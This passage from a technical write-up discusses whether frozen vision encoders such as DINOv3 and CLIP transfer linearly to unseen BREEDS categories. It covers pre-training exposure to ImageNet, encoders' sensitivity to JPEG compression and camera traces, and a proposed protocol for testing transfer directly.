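The final mixture also contains ImageNet, and a tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet alone. DINOv3 has therefore trained on the target breeds of every BREEDS task, though without their labels. The theory of linear transferability assumes this exposure, so it does not invalidate BREEDS as a test of transfer. However, a good BREEDS score would not show that DINOv3 can handle breeds it has never encountered.

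Target labels in the pre-training data are a bigger problem, because a probe fitted only on source labels would benefit from them indirectly. An encoder trained with ImageNet's labels has already been trained to classify the target breeds. If a contrastive encoder was trained on captions, those captions may name many of the breeds too.

### Encoders can recognise the camera

Pre-training can also introduce spurious attributes that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that linear classifiers on frozen features can predict a photograph's JPEG compression settings and the camera that took it.

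To see whether these traces affect recognition, they classified ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the second, images of the correct class had a different compression and all others had the same one as the test image. The difference in accuracy measures how much the encoder relies on compression. The second condition resembles the comparison of α with β, because the nearest neighbour can be either an image of the correct class or one that shares only the attribute.

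Stojnić and colleagues tested three families of encoder:

- **Contrastive training on images and captions:** CLIP, SigLIP and a version of ConvNeXt. These were among the most sensitive.
- **Training with class labels:** a vision transformer and another ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt was also highly sensitive.
- **Self-supervised training without captions:** DINO and DINOv2, which are not contrastive in the sense used here. They were less sensitive but not immune.

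The likely cause is that subject and camera settings are associated. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs with captions about plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which this association was weak, natural or strong. Stronger associations led to more interference from the camera.

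The experiments did not include encoders like SimCLR, which use no captions. Such encoders may be less sensitive to compression, because training with colour changes, greyscale and blur reduced the effect considerably, and SimCLR already distorts colours and blurs images. But compression can also help an encoder match two crops of the same photograph, which could make it more sensitive.

Traces left in images by cameras and compression complicate tests on shifted versions of ImageNet. Adding augmentations that included greyscale raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Greyscale images resemble sketches, so the gain on sketches may have little to do with cameras. A second experiment kept the encoder frozen and added a linear layer trained to hide the compression settings. This layer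 improved accuracy on shifted images in many cases, mostly for the encoders most sensitive to those settings, but it sometimes reduced DINOv2's accuracy.

BREEDS avoids differences between image collections but not differences between ImageNet classes. The association between class and compression in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it probably explains little of the large drop on target breeds. Varying the compression at random would at least break its connection with the class, whereas recompressing all the images in the same way would leave some traces of the original compression.

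### A direct test of linear transferability

A direct test needs a frozen contrastive encoder and a head fitted only on source labels. The head's penalty, the power $t$ in PFA and the encoder's stopping point must also be chosen without target labels, because tuning on those labels would reveal which head transfers.

Measuring robustness also requires knowing which images the encoder was pre-trained on. On Living-17, a researcher could train one encoder on images from all 68 groups, as the theory assumes, and another on images from only the 34 source groups. Neither encoder should be trained with captions or class labels. Comparing the two would show how much transfer depends on having target images in the positive-pair graph.

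Separating failures of the head from failures of the encoder then requires two heads per encoder, one fitted on source labels and a reference head fitted on labels for every group. A third classifier that predicts all 68 groups separately would help show whether the encoder has merged groups or arranged them in the flipped layout.

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per group, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points for an accuracy of 50%. Testing on 300 training images per group, held out from both pre-training and training the heads, would reduce this to about 3 points. Repeating the test with new random splits would show whether the result depends on which breeds were in the source.

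The results should include source and target accuracy for every group, since an average could hide a few breeds that are nearly always misclassified.
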